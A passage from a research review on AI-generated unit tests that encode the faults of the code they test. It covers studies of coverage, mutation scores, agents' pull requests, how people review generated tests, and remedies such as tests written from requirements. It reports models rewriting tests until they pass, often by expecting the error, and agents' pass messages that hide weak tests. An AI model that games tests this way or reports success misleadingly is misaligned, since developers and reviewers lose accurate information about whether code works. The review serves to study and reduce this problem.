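| Bug-confirming, as a share of the tests that passed on the faulty code | 21% | 11% | 29% |

Bug-confirming tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as bug-revealing ones. The bottom row, calculated from the published counts, is closer to what a tool's user would see, because they would get only the passing tests. Those shares are well above the 6% that Zhao and colleagues found for real Java bugs. The task probably explains much of the gap, because each test here had to run the changed lines, often close to the fault, and the model kept revising it until it passed.

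In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer (the routine that searches for the best value), so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the default call should raise an error. Once someone fixes the check, the call works and the test fails.

Errors like this one were common. Between 37% and 57% of the bug-confirming tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the bug-revealing tests, plausibly because expecting the error is the easiest way to make a test pass when the code crashes. Even without the tests that expected an error, bug-confirming tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as bug-revealing ones.

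Results varied widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, the model wrote a bug-confirming test for at least one of the planted faults. In 36 others it wrote none, and in one pandas pull request 85% of the tests confirmed the fault. The averages for single projects are therefore imprecise, and SciPy's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%.

The model had seen the code from before the pull request, so its tests might have reflected the old behaviour instead of copying the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues also ruled out this explanation by running the bug-confirming tests on the old code. The old behaviour explained only 0.2% of the cases they could compare.

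The study can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of the loop. Some tests may have expected the correct result before the revisions changed them, but the study doesn't show how many. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment without requiring tests to pass.

The faults were also artificial. A swapped operator is simpler than most misunderstandings, and many of the bug-revealing tests caught obvious faults that a developer would be unlikely to make. Tests might therefore reveal real bugs even less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and newer ones have replaced it. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would better follow the instruction to make a test pass, which could produce more tests that confirm bugs, but they didn't try one. They also assumed that the developer accepts every test without reading it.

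### How long the tests last

The researchers followed 2,480 bug-confirming tests in their projects for up to 49 more pull requests and up to 14 months. After each pull request, they planted the same fault in the new code and reran the test on both the faulty and the correct version.

At the end of the history, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still confirmed their fault. Nearly all the rest stopped because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The rewrite removed the fault, but nothing had detected it, and the test stayed in the suite.

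These percentages are not very surprising, because nobody in the simulation edits the test or repairs the fault, and a test that passes on a piece of code will normally keep passing until one of them changes. The study can't show how long maintainers would leave such a test unchanged in a real project, where users report bugs and developers fix them.

It does show that ordinary work on the rest of a project rarely exposes the problem. In only seven of the 2,480 cases, all seven in pandas, did a later change cause a generated test to fail on the fault. For example, one group of faults replaced a name in the list of required packages with an empty string. A later pull request added code that tried to load every package on the list, and the code crashed on the empty name.

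The researchers removed any faults that the projects' own tests caught at the start. Tests written by the developers later failed on the remaining faults in 36% of the SciPy cases, 8% of the pandas cases and 6% of the Qiskit cases. A developer whose test failed in this way would have found two tests in the same suite with contradictory requirements for the code.

### When faults accumulate

A project that accepts generated tests with every change could collect several such faults. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated this by starting from one pull request and moving through the later ones. At each step they added one randomly chosen fault and the test that confirmed it, if a fault was available and no earlier fault was in the same file. They completed 246 such runs, and in each one all the added faults stayed in the code together.

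The code gained about one fault for every two pull requests. By the end of a run, it contained about 13 faults on average in SciPy and 10 to 11 in the other two projects. The longest runs reached more than 20. Tests still confirmed 83% to 92% of the accumulated faults.

The many faults in one program almost never interfered with each other's tests. In 44,974 checks of a test on its own fault, the other faults made the test fail only 55 times.

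The developers' tests caught at least 14% of the faults in Qiskit, 21% in pandas and 30% in SciPy. The true figures could be as high as 34%, 41% and 57%, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't trace those failures to a particular fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues call this trial a deliberately adverse stress test. Real projects don't merge a hidden fault with every second pull request, so the number of faults reflects the trial's design and is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that tests that confirm bugs don't conflict with each other, so a suite can hold a dozen of them and pass every time.

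### Why the usual scores look good

Every test the researchers kept ran the changed lines, so a team that judged these tests by coverage would have been satisfied. But between 41% and 70% of the tests in each project were neutral.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* reports a strong correlation (0.86) between models' average branch coverage and the share of real bugs their tests caught when the models wrote tests from correct Java code. But among suites by the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2, so even with correct code, coverage is better for choosing between models than for judging a particular suite. When the models worked from faulty code, the correlation was weak whichever way the researchers calculated it.

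Mutation scores followed a similar pattern with correct code. The researchers didn't calculate them for faulty code, because the method requires every test to pass on the original program before it is run on the mutants. Calculating a score would require removing the failing tests, which include all the tests that reveal the bug. The score would then cover only tests that missed the bug or confirmed it, which are also the only tests left by the tools' own filter.

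Coverage also does little to distinguish good suites from bad ones. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) generated tests for 100 Python classes with each combination of four prompts and ten model settings, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Among the suites that ran, line and branch coverage were close to the maximum for every combination. The share of suites that ran varied much more than coverage, and mutation scores varied somewhat more.

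*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* examined cases where models write both the code and the tests. Five models wrote solutions to programming tasks, and the researchers selected 6,066 faulty ones. They dropped faults that at least a quarter of the available tests triggered, and from each model's solutions to a task they kept the fault hardest to trigger.

They then simulated a tester who relies on coverage. For each faulty program, they drew tests at random from a pool of AI-written tests and kept each one that raised coverage, until the selected tests covered as much as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times per fault for line coverage and for branch coverage, and did the same with the mutation score.

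| Measure used to choose the tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

The tests often made the faulty program return a wrong result, but hardly ever rejected it. In an extreme case, GPT-5-mini's programs for BigCodeBench, the selected tests triggered around 80% of the faults but detected at most 1%. Even the full pools of tests detected only 3% to 8% of the faults, depending on the collection of tasks, so how the tests were chosen was not the main problem.

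These rates are lower than the 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues found for tests from a coding session, possibly in part because the selected faults were difficult. As in that trial, a suite can miss a fault without containing a test that confirms the bug. But these suites would have had coverage and mutation scores as high as those of the pools they came from.

The researchers also kept the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the code, and had models write new assertions from the task description. Detection rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the suites chosen by mutation score but didn't change for those chosen by coverage. The researchers attribute the lack of change to the inputs staying the same, but the inputs also stayed the same in the suites that improved, so the result is hard to interpret.

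### Tests in agents' real pull requests

Nobody has measured how often bug-confirming tests enter real projects through coding agents. A researcher needs to run a test on a repaired version of the code to recognise it as bug-confirming. Studies of agents' public pull requests look at simpler things, such as whether agents add tests, what those tests run and whether they contain assertions.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 50.4% of the agents' pull requests that changed code didn't change any tests. When agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised the coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In the Python pull requests, agents tended to add tests that ran other parts of the program. A test that never runs the new code can neither confirm nor reveal a bug in it, but the pull request still arrives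 with passing tests.

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) report in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that the share of pull requests with tests has been growing, and that these pull requests tend to be larger and take longer to complete. Milanese and colleagues note in their summary of that work that later commits often revise the tests before the pull request is finished. The simulation's assumption that nobody touches the tests is therefore too pessimistic for some projects.

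Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched for typical assertion patterns in 86,156 changes to test files, which came from 33,596 pull requests by five agents. In 80.2% of the changes, they found no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists.

That figure comes from a search of only the lines an agent had added, so a small edit to a file full of good assertions could count as having none. This problem doesn't arise in new files, where the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex accounted for 65% of them.

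The labels also describe the form of an assertion, not whether it is correct. `assert shipping_cost(50) == 5` compares a value, so it would count as strong even though it confirms the shop's bug. The correct test of `StringUtils.equals` would count as weak because it uses `assertTrue`. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that a strong label doesn't show that an assertion checks the right property.

Milanese and colleagues make the comparison with people that this study lacks. In their 391 Java projects, 6.4% of the test methods in pull requests with agent involvement had no assertion, compared with 10.6% in those without. Part of the difference may come from people moving their checks into helper methods, which the researchers didn't count. Milanese and colleagues looked at whole new test methods, accepted any kind of assertion, and used more recent pull requests, which may be why their result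 seems to contradict the 80.2%.

Milanese and colleagues also found that, within the same project and for changes of the same size, pull requests with agent involvement were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a new test than those without. They were 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. This difference bears on how long tests stay in a project, though it doesn't show that the extra tests are wrong. A study by Sawada and colleagues, which Milanese and colleagues cite, found that people do most of the later maintenance on the files that agents create.

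## How developers come to rely on passing tests

A developer who compared every assertion with the specification could remove many bug-confirming tests before merging. Most trials so far have not included such a developer, and in the simulation by Charoosaei and colleagues, the developer accepts every test unread. Experiments have measured how well people catch wrong assertions when a researcher asks them to look, but it is much less certain how often developers look in ordinary work.

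### Starting from generated tests

The most detailed experiments predate language models. EvoSuite, a test generator, copies what the code returns into its assertions, so its users have to find and correct the wrong ones. In 2013, Fraser, Staats and colleagues reported an experiment with 49 people, most of them computer science students, in *Does Automated White-Box Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*

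Each participant had an hour to test one Java class with five planted faults, using the class's documentation as the specification. About half wrote their tests by hand. The others started from a suite that EvoSuite had generated from the faulty class. The researchers asked this second group to edit the generated tests to fail wherever the code was wrong, delete tests they didn't like, and add their own.

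Some of the generated tests confirmed a fault but would have revealed it if their expected value had been corrected. In their 2015 paper, Fraser and colleagues estimated how many of the five faults each starting suite could have exposed this way. The table shows the averages.

| Java class | Faults the generated suite could have exposed | Faults found with the tool | Faults found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
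| `Option` | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| `Rational` | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| `DocType` | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For `Option`, the tool's users reached a median branch coverage of 86%, compared with 21% for people working by hand. The tool's users still found fewer than half as many faults, although the groups were too small to rule out chance. If they had corrected every wrong assertion in the tests they started with, those tests would have exposed about eight times as many faults as the users found.

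Most of the wrong assertions stayed in place. At the end of the hour, the tool users' suites for `Option` contained an average of 8.5 tests that failed on the correct class, compared with 1.2 in the handwritten suites. The tool users' average had not fallen since the start.

The figures for `DocType` don't represent EvoSuite's normal performance, because a set-up mistake kept it from loading another class it needed, so it wrote many tests that expected a loading error. None of the participants noticed the problem. They deleted some of the tests but put most of their effort into the rest. Fraser and colleagues concluded that testers tend to stay close to the suite they start with, even when it is very bad.

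In the second experiment, 48 other students each tested one class by hand and a different one with the tool. Coverage was again higher with the tool, and the number of faults found again didn't differ significantly for any class. The results for wrong assertions were mixed this time. Tool users finished `Option` with 10.5 wrong tests on average, compared with 1.6 for people working by hand. But for `Rational`, people working by hand wrote more wrong tests, 9.5 compared with 5.1. Some tool users did correct its assertions, and people can also misread a specification when they write tests by hand.

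After using the tool, 54 of 73 participants disagreed with the questionnaire statement that they were certain they had found all the bugs. After testing by hand, 50 of 72 disagreed, so the generated tests didn't make people claim more certainty. Three quarters of the tool's users said it was easier to confirm a suggested assertion than to write one, but many of them had left wrong assertions unchanged despite doubting the suite as a whole. Lack of time only partly explains this, since 50 of the 73 said they had had enough time.

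EvoSuite's tests were also harder to read than a language model's. They used random strings such as "MGRFCXLD" as input and variable names such as `docType0`. When Fraser and colleagues asked for suggestions after the second experiment, participants requested explanations in the tests in 23 comments and more meaningful names in 18. Language models provide both, but these experiments don't show whether a clear name helps a reader notice that an expected value is wrong or makes the wrong value more convincing.

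### Judging whether an assertion is right

Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, tested only how well people read assertions. Their 54 participants were master's students who had taken a course on software testing. They planted three faults in each of two open-source projects, a Bitcoin library and a mathematics library, and used Microsoft's IntelliTest to generate tests from the faulty code. One fault made a comparison of two amounts always return "true", so a generated test could assert that two different amounts were equal.

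Each of the 54 students labelled 15 tests as correct or wrong. They worked in a normal development environment, and comments in the code described the intended behaviour. The median error rate was 33% for the bug-confirming tests and 25% for the correct ones. Only two students labelled all 15 tests correctly. They spent about two minutes on each test on average.

Suppose a suite has one bug-confirming test and ten correct ones. At these rates, a reader has about a two-in-three chance of spotting the bad test and will also reject two or three good ones. Someone then has to work out which rejected test is wrong.

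The students had an advantage over most reviewers, because judging the tests was their whole task and they knew that some might be wrong, but they were less familiar with the code. A developer at the shop who knows that an order of 50 ships free would need only a few seconds to reject a test that expects a fee of 5. *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2021) presented a larger version of the study, with 106 participants, and again found that the task was not trivial.

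Honfi and Micskei summarise two earlier studies with similar results. Staats and colleagues gave people printouts of one Java class with conditions that a tool had labelled as always true, and the participants struggled to tell which were correct. Pastore and colleagues paid members of the public to check assertions against the documentation. The workers found faults but misjudged several of the harder cases.

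These results also affect how to read older research on test generators. Honfi and Micskei note that evaluations often counted a test as a success if it passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, in other words, if it confirmed the bug. The evaluators assumed that a developer would read the assertion, see the wrong value and discover the bug. If the developer doesn't read the assertion or accepts the wrong value, the test keeps passing while the bug remains and fails when someone fixes it.

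### Approving proposed tests one at a time

People seem to do better when a tool has them judge one test at a time. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues built such a tool, TiCoder, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for a request. The programmer sees one of the tests and says whether it matches what they want. TiCoder then discards every program that contradicts the answer.

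In the shop example, the developer might be asked whether `shipping_cost(50) == 5` is right. If the developer answers no, every program that charges 5 for that order is ruled out. The developer acts as the oracle, and a test that would otherwise confirm the bug becomes useful because it is posed as a question.

TiCoder chooses the question that divides the remaining programs most evenly. If *p* of them pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

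min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

and the tool asks about the test with the highest score. All plausible shipping functions return 0 for an order of 80, so a test for that order scores zero and the developer never has to consider it. A test for 50 scores highly if about half the programs use `>` and the rest use `>=`.

Fifteen programmers from industry and universities tried the method on three short Python tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, four of which were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5, and participants had to say which program, if any, was correct. Each participant did one task with no tests, one by approving or rejecting two proposed tests, and one by supplying the expected results for two test inputs.

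| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence in the answer (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both drops in mental load are statistically significant. The rise to 64% and the differences in time and confidence are not.

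Part of the gain may come from having fewer programs to compare. When participants judged the tests correctly, TiCoder had already removed one or two of the faulty programs, and the experiment doesn't separate that help from the effect of thinking about the tests.

People could reject a plainly wrong test. In one task, a function had to recognise two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and both proposed tests expected the wrong result. One expected the function to accept "Hello_world", which has a capital letter. Everyone asked to approve or reject these tests rejected them.

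In another, harder case, the function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test expecting 0 approved it, but half of the people who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3, presumably because 3 is the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that expected 3. A reader who shares the test author's misunderstanding has no reason to object to the test. Only about five people did each task in each way, so the result is only a hint.

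In TiCoder, a wrong answer from the programmer removes every correct program. To see how well the method could work, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the programmer with a reference solution that always answered correctly. After one question, GPT-4-32k's top-ranked program was right for 82% of tasks in one collection, up from 67%, and for 76% in another, up from 61%. They call such results an upper limit because people sometimes answer wrongly.

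### Looking for bugs with a language model

*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who used language models found more bugs than people who tested by hand. Thirty master's students, most of whom also worked part-time in software or related fields, had an hour to test a Java library of about 2,800 lines using tools they chose themselves, mainly ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Their results were compared with those of 48 people who had tested the same library by hand in a 2012 study.

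| Average per person | With a language model | By hand, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% |
| Faults found, out of 38 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Tests that wrongly failed correct code | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The contrast with the EvoSuite experiments probably comes from the source of the expected results. Ramler and colleagues gave the students the documentation and a compiled version of the library, but not its source code, so the models couldn't copy faulty results from it. The library also closely resembled Java's collection classes, and the models' training data would have covered how those classes should behave.

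The two groups also worked more than ten years apart, and students weren't randomly assigned to them. Students in the newer study could withhold their results, and three of 34 did. Only one of the 30 students whose results were included found no faults, compared with seven of the 48 in the older group, so some weak results may be missing. But missing weak results can't easily explain why the ten best students with a language model together found 31 different faults, while the ten best without one found 24.

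One student wrote 31 tests that didn't run any code from the library the student was supposed to check. The tests mistakenly used similar classes from Java's standard library instead.

The students knew that the library had faults, and their task was to deliver tests that failed. The experiment therefore shows how well people look for bugs with a model's help when they know there are some to find. A developer who has just received a finished feature and a passing test suite has no such sign that the code contains a bug.

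### Stated worry and observed checking

Surveys from 2026 report plenty of worry about AI-written code, but their main findings concern the code, not its tests. Undo, which sells AI-powered root-cause analysis, paid the research firm Coleman Parkes to carry out one of them. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), coding agents had sped up coding and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining the code. That conclusion is plausible, although Undo has a commercial interest in it.

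*Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a study which found that verification "has not kept pace with that shift". In another survey, described in *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026), nearly all heads of security were worried, and a third said they still relied on reading code by hand before launch. This doesn't show that the other two thirds had let passing tests replace reading, since they may use other checks, and heads of security don't necessarily know what each developer reads.

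Recordings of people at work are better evidence than surveys, because what people say can differ from what they do, as the EvoSuite users' answers showed. Fakhoury and colleagues recorded participants' sessions and describe several people who had no tests to help them and chose a wrong program. One didn't run any of the five programs. Two others ran only some, starting from a guess about which was right. Across the study, people who spent longer on a task were no more likely to get it right.

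The developers in these studies did short tasks while a researcher watched. A study of ordinary work would have to record which files developers open before they merge a change, and for how long, to show whether they rely on tests instead of reading the code.

### Two accounts from practice

In *Circular Validation*, Tsiokos describes a team that shipped a feature with 94% test coverage and every automated check passing. Within a week, support requests arrived because the feature overstated discounts by up to five percentage points. An AI assistant had written the tests from the code and repeated the code's arithmetic mistake in them. Tsiokos, who advised the team, blames the tests, but the account gives no details that an outsider could check.

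The article's example code miscalculates discounts by dividing the saving by the new price instead of the old one. If a product's price falls from $100 to $80, the code gives a discount of 25% instead of 20%. One test requests all products with a discount of at least 30% and passes when the code returns two results, a phone reduced from $800 to $600 and a bag reduced from $300 to $150. The phone's real discount is 25%, so the test confirms the bug by including it.

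A comment in the same test shows the bag's discount calculated as 100%, which would make the bag free. A reader who thought about that comment could have found the bug without looking at the function.

Tsiokos recommends treating it as a warning sign when every generated test passes on the first run. Such a result is a reasonable prompt to check where the expected values came from, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong, because correct code also passes good tests on the first run.

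The second account comes from the user forum of Cursor, a coding tool. In *Is AI doing a better job writing tests than writing code?*, a developer writes that an agent produces 99.9% of the code in their projects. The developer requires the agent to keep test coverage at 75% or more "so it can catch its own bugs", and reports that new bugs or regressions usually appear when they drop this rule.

That experience is believable even if many of the tests copy their expected results from the code, because such tests can still catch regressions. But the developer notices only bugs that make a test fail or turn up in use, so a bug that a test confirms can stay hidden for a long time. The post ends with a doubt about whether the tests are any better than the code.

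### From a passing test to trust

None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI-written passing tests on trust. To do that, researchers could give two groups the same faulty code, show only one group a passing AI-written test suite, and compare how many people in each group found the bug or approved the change. Without such a result, any explanation of how passing tests lead to trust has to combine five proposed steps, some better supported than others.

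A passing test looks the same to developers whoever wrote it. When a team writes tests first, someone decides on the expected result before the code exists and usually watches the test fail, which is a sign that it can detect missing behaviour. When a model writes a test for finished code, the test often passes straight away, so nobody has seen it fail. Developers may still trust a passing test as much as they always have, and then the tests reassure them without checking much.

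This is an argument rather than a measured result. Fraser and colleagues make a related argument to explain why people worked so hard on useless generated tests. Programmers expect everyday tools such as compilers to give accurate information, and they may expect the same of a test generator. The experiment recorded this work but not the reason for it. Fraser and colleagues also predict that people will stop trusting a tool that keeps wasting their time, so the habit could weaken with experience.

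Rules that require a certain coverage before a merge may add to the effect. In trials, models have reached high coverage with tests that missed most faults, so weak tests can satisfy such a rule. Reviewers may then read the code less closely, but this is an assumption. The forum developer's 75% and the 94% in Tsiokos's account show that people pay attention to coverage, but not that they review less carefully because of it.

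The assistant's own report of success may also influence developers. They often read a short message saying that the work is complete and the tests pass before they see any code. Researchers have measured how little an agent's final test result is worth, but it is a separate question how far developers believe such messages. A trial could measure this by varying the message while keeping the code the same.

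The amount of code to read is a better supported explanation, because several studies recorded time. Students in Honfi and Micskei's study needed about two minutes to judge a test. Some of the EvoSuite users spent roughly three minutes on each generated test before they began testing in earnest. Students in Ramler and colleagues' study submitted 59 tests each on average after an hour's work. At two minutes per test, checking them would take almost two hours. One student submitted 321 tests, which leaves 11 seconds for each, including the time to generate and run it.

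People who choose the expected value themselves may need less time to check it, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, they make it unlikely that the student with 321 tests examined each one carefully. It is less clear what people do when they can't read everything. They might rely on the tests passing, read a sample, or concentrate on the riskiest parts.

The last proposed step is that developers review tests less closely than other code. This is plausible because customers never run the tests, a wrong assertion doesn't crash the product, and long lists of similar assertions are dull to read. But the experiments above support it only indirectly. The EvoSuite users and Honfi and Micskei's students overlooked wrong assertions, but neither study had people review ordinary code for comparison. The participants may have been just as likely to miss a bug in the function itself.

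### When relying on the tests is reasonable

A developer who merges code because its tests pass isn't necessarily careless. Passing even a weak test suite makes a bug slightly less likely, and reading the tests takes time that could go to other work. Whether to read them depends on how much harm a missed bug would do.

If the only aim is to catch bug-confirming tests, reading AI-written tests saves time when the average bug behind such a test would cause more than about 55 hours of work. This rough estimate uses the Java experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which models wrote about 11 tests per method. At two minutes per test, checking them would take 22 minutes per method. If one method in 20 has a bug, about one method in 100 will have a bug-confirming test. A reader who notices two thirds of such tests would find one for every 150 methods, after about 55 hours of reading.

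A bug in a script that renames one person's holiday photos is unlikely to cost that much. A wrong discount in a large shop easily could, and Tsiokos notes that a rounding error can add up over millions of transactions. The calculation leaves out that a person reading the tests may also notice missing cases or an unclear requirement, which makes the reading more valuable. It also leaves out the extra time needed to sort out the correct tests that the reader will wrongly reject.

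The frequency of serious errors also matters. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Errors in AI code can therefore be serious, but this figure doesn't show how many changes caused no outage, how long the outages lasted or whether the faulty code had passed its tests.

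A developer also has to know in advance that errors will do little harm, and that can change. The shop might first use `shipping_cost` to show a rough estimate on a product page, where a wrong fee for an order of exactly 50 matters little. A year later, another developer might use the same function to charge customers at checkout. Unreviewed tests can outlast many changes to a project, so that developer would see the tests pass and might not know that nobody had ever read them.

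## Trials of remedies

Most developers do not have time to read every generated test, so researchers have looked for ways to make the tests more reliable before anyone reads them. A remedy can stop tests from confirming bugs only if the expected results come from something other than the code being tested, such as a requirement, the documentation, an earlier version of the program, or a person who knows what the code should do.

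### A description in place of the code

Models write better tests from a task description than from faulty code, but much existing code has no usable description. Zhao and colleagues had a model read a method and describe what it was meant to do, without quoting the code. The model then wrote tests from that description and the surrounding code, with the method's body removed, so the expected results came from its guess at the programmer's intention.

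The trial used the same 318 faulty Java methods and 13 model settings as the main experiment. It also tested a stronger prompt, which told the model to look for logical mistakes and missing safeguards and then describe how the method would work once repaired. The table shows averages per model setting.

| What the test writer saw | Bug-confirming tests | Bug-revealing tests | Methods with a bug-confirming test | Methods with a bug-revealing test |
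|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 | 62 | 45 |
| Description and faulty code | 146 | 122 | 61 | 52 |
| Description | 113 | 187 | 48 | 73 |
| Description from the stronger prompt | 87 | 230 | 42 | 87 |

Replacing the code with a description increased the number of bug-revealing tests in all 13 settings and reduced the number of bug-confirming tests in 12. Among the tests that gave different verdicts on the faulty and repaired code, the share that confirmed the bug fell from 57% to 38%, and to 28% with the stronger prompt. Providing both the code and the description eliminated most of the improvement.

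Models also revised failed tests better when they weren't shown the faulty code. Over three rounds of revision, models working from a description added an average of 36 tests that revealed bugs and 18 that confirmed them. For models given the faulty code, those numbers were almost exactly reversed.

One method in the study builds a piece of a web page from text supplied by the caller. It should convert characters with a special meaning in web pages, but the faulty version inserted the text unchanged. The basic prompt produced a description saying that the supplied text should already be converted, which made the bug look like the caller's responsibility. Three of the tests written from that description confirmed the bug, and none revealed it. The stronger prompt produced a description saying that the method itself does the conversion, and five tests revealed the bug.

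To see how often this happened, two people read all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus had written with the stronger prompt. The table combines the results for both models.

| The description | Number | Led to a bug-confirming test | Led to a bug-revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct behaviour | 349 | 7% | 39% |
| Repeated the bug | 114 | 41% | 18% |
| Did neither | 173 | 7% | 18% |

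More than half of the descriptions stated the correct behaviour, even though the models were given only the faulty code. When the description was correct, the tests still missed the bug in about 60% of cases, perhaps often because no test used an input that triggered it.

This remedy would probably fail for the shop, because a description written from the faulty function would say that orders over 50 ship free. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may also lack the knowledge to infer what private or highly specialised code is meant to do.

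### Assertions from written requirements

A model doesn't have to guess what code is meant to do if someone has written it down. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) tried this on ten real bugs from Commons Lang, the Java library that contains `StringUtils.equals`. For each bug, Ma and Eisty compared the code before and after the repair and wrote the intended behaviour as a plain-language requirement, deliberately leaving some of it vague.

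Five models received the requirement and the method's basic outline, but no code or examples. Each model wrote an oracle as a small program that works out the right answer for any input. Ma and Eisty also wrote an oracle by hand for each bug and compared its answers with those of the models' oracles on a set of test cases.

DeepSeek-V3's oracles agreed with the handwritten ones in 89% of cases on average, compared with 66% for Mistral 7B, the weakest model. Every model handled a rule about time zones perfectly, but none did well on a rule that chooses a type of number by counting digits. Accuracy had no clear relation to how vague a requirement was, though ten bugs are too few to rule out a relation.

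For four of the five models, the oracles matched the requirement slightly better than they matched the library. One would expect this, because the models never saw the library's code and so couldn't have copied a bug from it.

With an accuracy of 89%, the oracles could still catch fewer than 89% of bugs, because an oracle can be wrong on just the few inputs that a bug affects. Their wrong answers would also cause false alarms on correct code.

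The biggest limitation is that Ma and Eisty already knew how each bug had been repaired when they wrote the requirements. A requirement written before the code might not mention the case that goes wrong. For example, if it says "large orders ship free" instead of "orders of 50 or more ship free", it doesn't settle whether an order of exactly 50 ships free. Ma and Eisty call their study a pilot, and it shows that the method can work when the requirement covers the case the code gets wrong.

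### Tests that must catch planted faults

Mutation-guided generation uses mutants to prompt a model for new tests as well as to score the old ones. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH that works this way. An engineer describes a kind of bug to guard against, such as a leak of private data. A model plants bugs of that kind in the code, and the tool keeps those that the existing tests miss. The tool also discards mutants that a model judges to behave just like the original code. A model then writes a test that must pass on the original code and fail on the mutant.

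In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from its apps and devices and obtained 571 tests. Of these, 277 covered no new lines, so a tool that selected tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73% of them.

The expected results still come from the current code, which the prompt labels "correct". This is reasonable for regression tests, and most mutants of the shipping function would lead to good tests. For example, if a mutant raises the threshold from 50 to 60, a test that correctly expects an order of 55 to ship free catches it.

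The mutant that changes `>` to `>=` is different because it repairs the bug. Suppose the shop's existing tests use orders of 20 and 80. These tests pass on the mutant, so the tool requires a new test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. The two versions differ only for an order of 50, where the original returns 5, so the only assertion of an exact fee that meets this condition is `shipping_cost(50) == 5`, which confirms the bug.

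The correct assertion, `shipping_cost(50) == 0`, earns no credit because it fails on the original code. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a system, meant for AI-written code, that removes any such test and labels it a "wrong-oracle test".

These trials don't measure how often a mutant happens to repair a bug. Neither does the 73% acceptance rate, since the engineers judged whether the tests were useful and didn't compare them with repaired code. Their review offers some protection, because ACH shows the engineer an example of the bug that each test catches. At the shop, the reviewer would see `>=` presented as the bug and might object if they knew the rule.

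### Tests meant to fail on a new change

Meta has also tried keeping tests that fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the code before a proposed change and fail after it. Harman and colleagues had proposed such tests, called catching tests. The expected result comes from the earlier version, and the engineer who made the change decides whether the difference is a mistake.

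Suppose the shop's old code correctly used `>=`, and an assistant rewrites it with `>`. A test that expects an order of 50 to ship free passes on the old code and fails on the new. The developer then gets a question such as "An order of 50 used to ship free and now costs 5. Is that expected?"

In one system, a model infers the purpose of a code change from its title, summary and code, and lists ways the change could go wrong. It plants those mistakes in the earlier version of the code and writes tests that catch them. The system then runs the tests on the real change. It found at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined, compared with 4.0% for a simpler version that treated each change as a planted bug without inferring its purpose.

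Almost all of these failures were false alarms, in which the change was intended or the test was wrong. Models and fixed rules sorted the failures by how likely they were to reveal a bug, which cut the work for human reviewers by about 70%. Becker and colleagues then contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have led to serious failures. The others needed only a few minutes to dismiss the question because they didn't have to read any test code.

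The one-in-five success rate applies only after this sorting, and the study doesn't count the bugs that the tests missed. The method can't find a bug that was already in the old version. It also doesn't help much with new code. When an assistant has just written `shipping_cost` for the first time, there is no earlier fee to compare with.

### Rules that hold for many inputs

A test can also check a rule instead of a single answer. A property-based test has a generator that chooses many inputs and an oracle that checks the same rule, or property, on each one. Here is one for the shop, written with the Python library Hypothesis:

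```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=50, max_value=1000))
def test_free_from_50(order_total):
    assert shipping_cost(order_total) == 0
```

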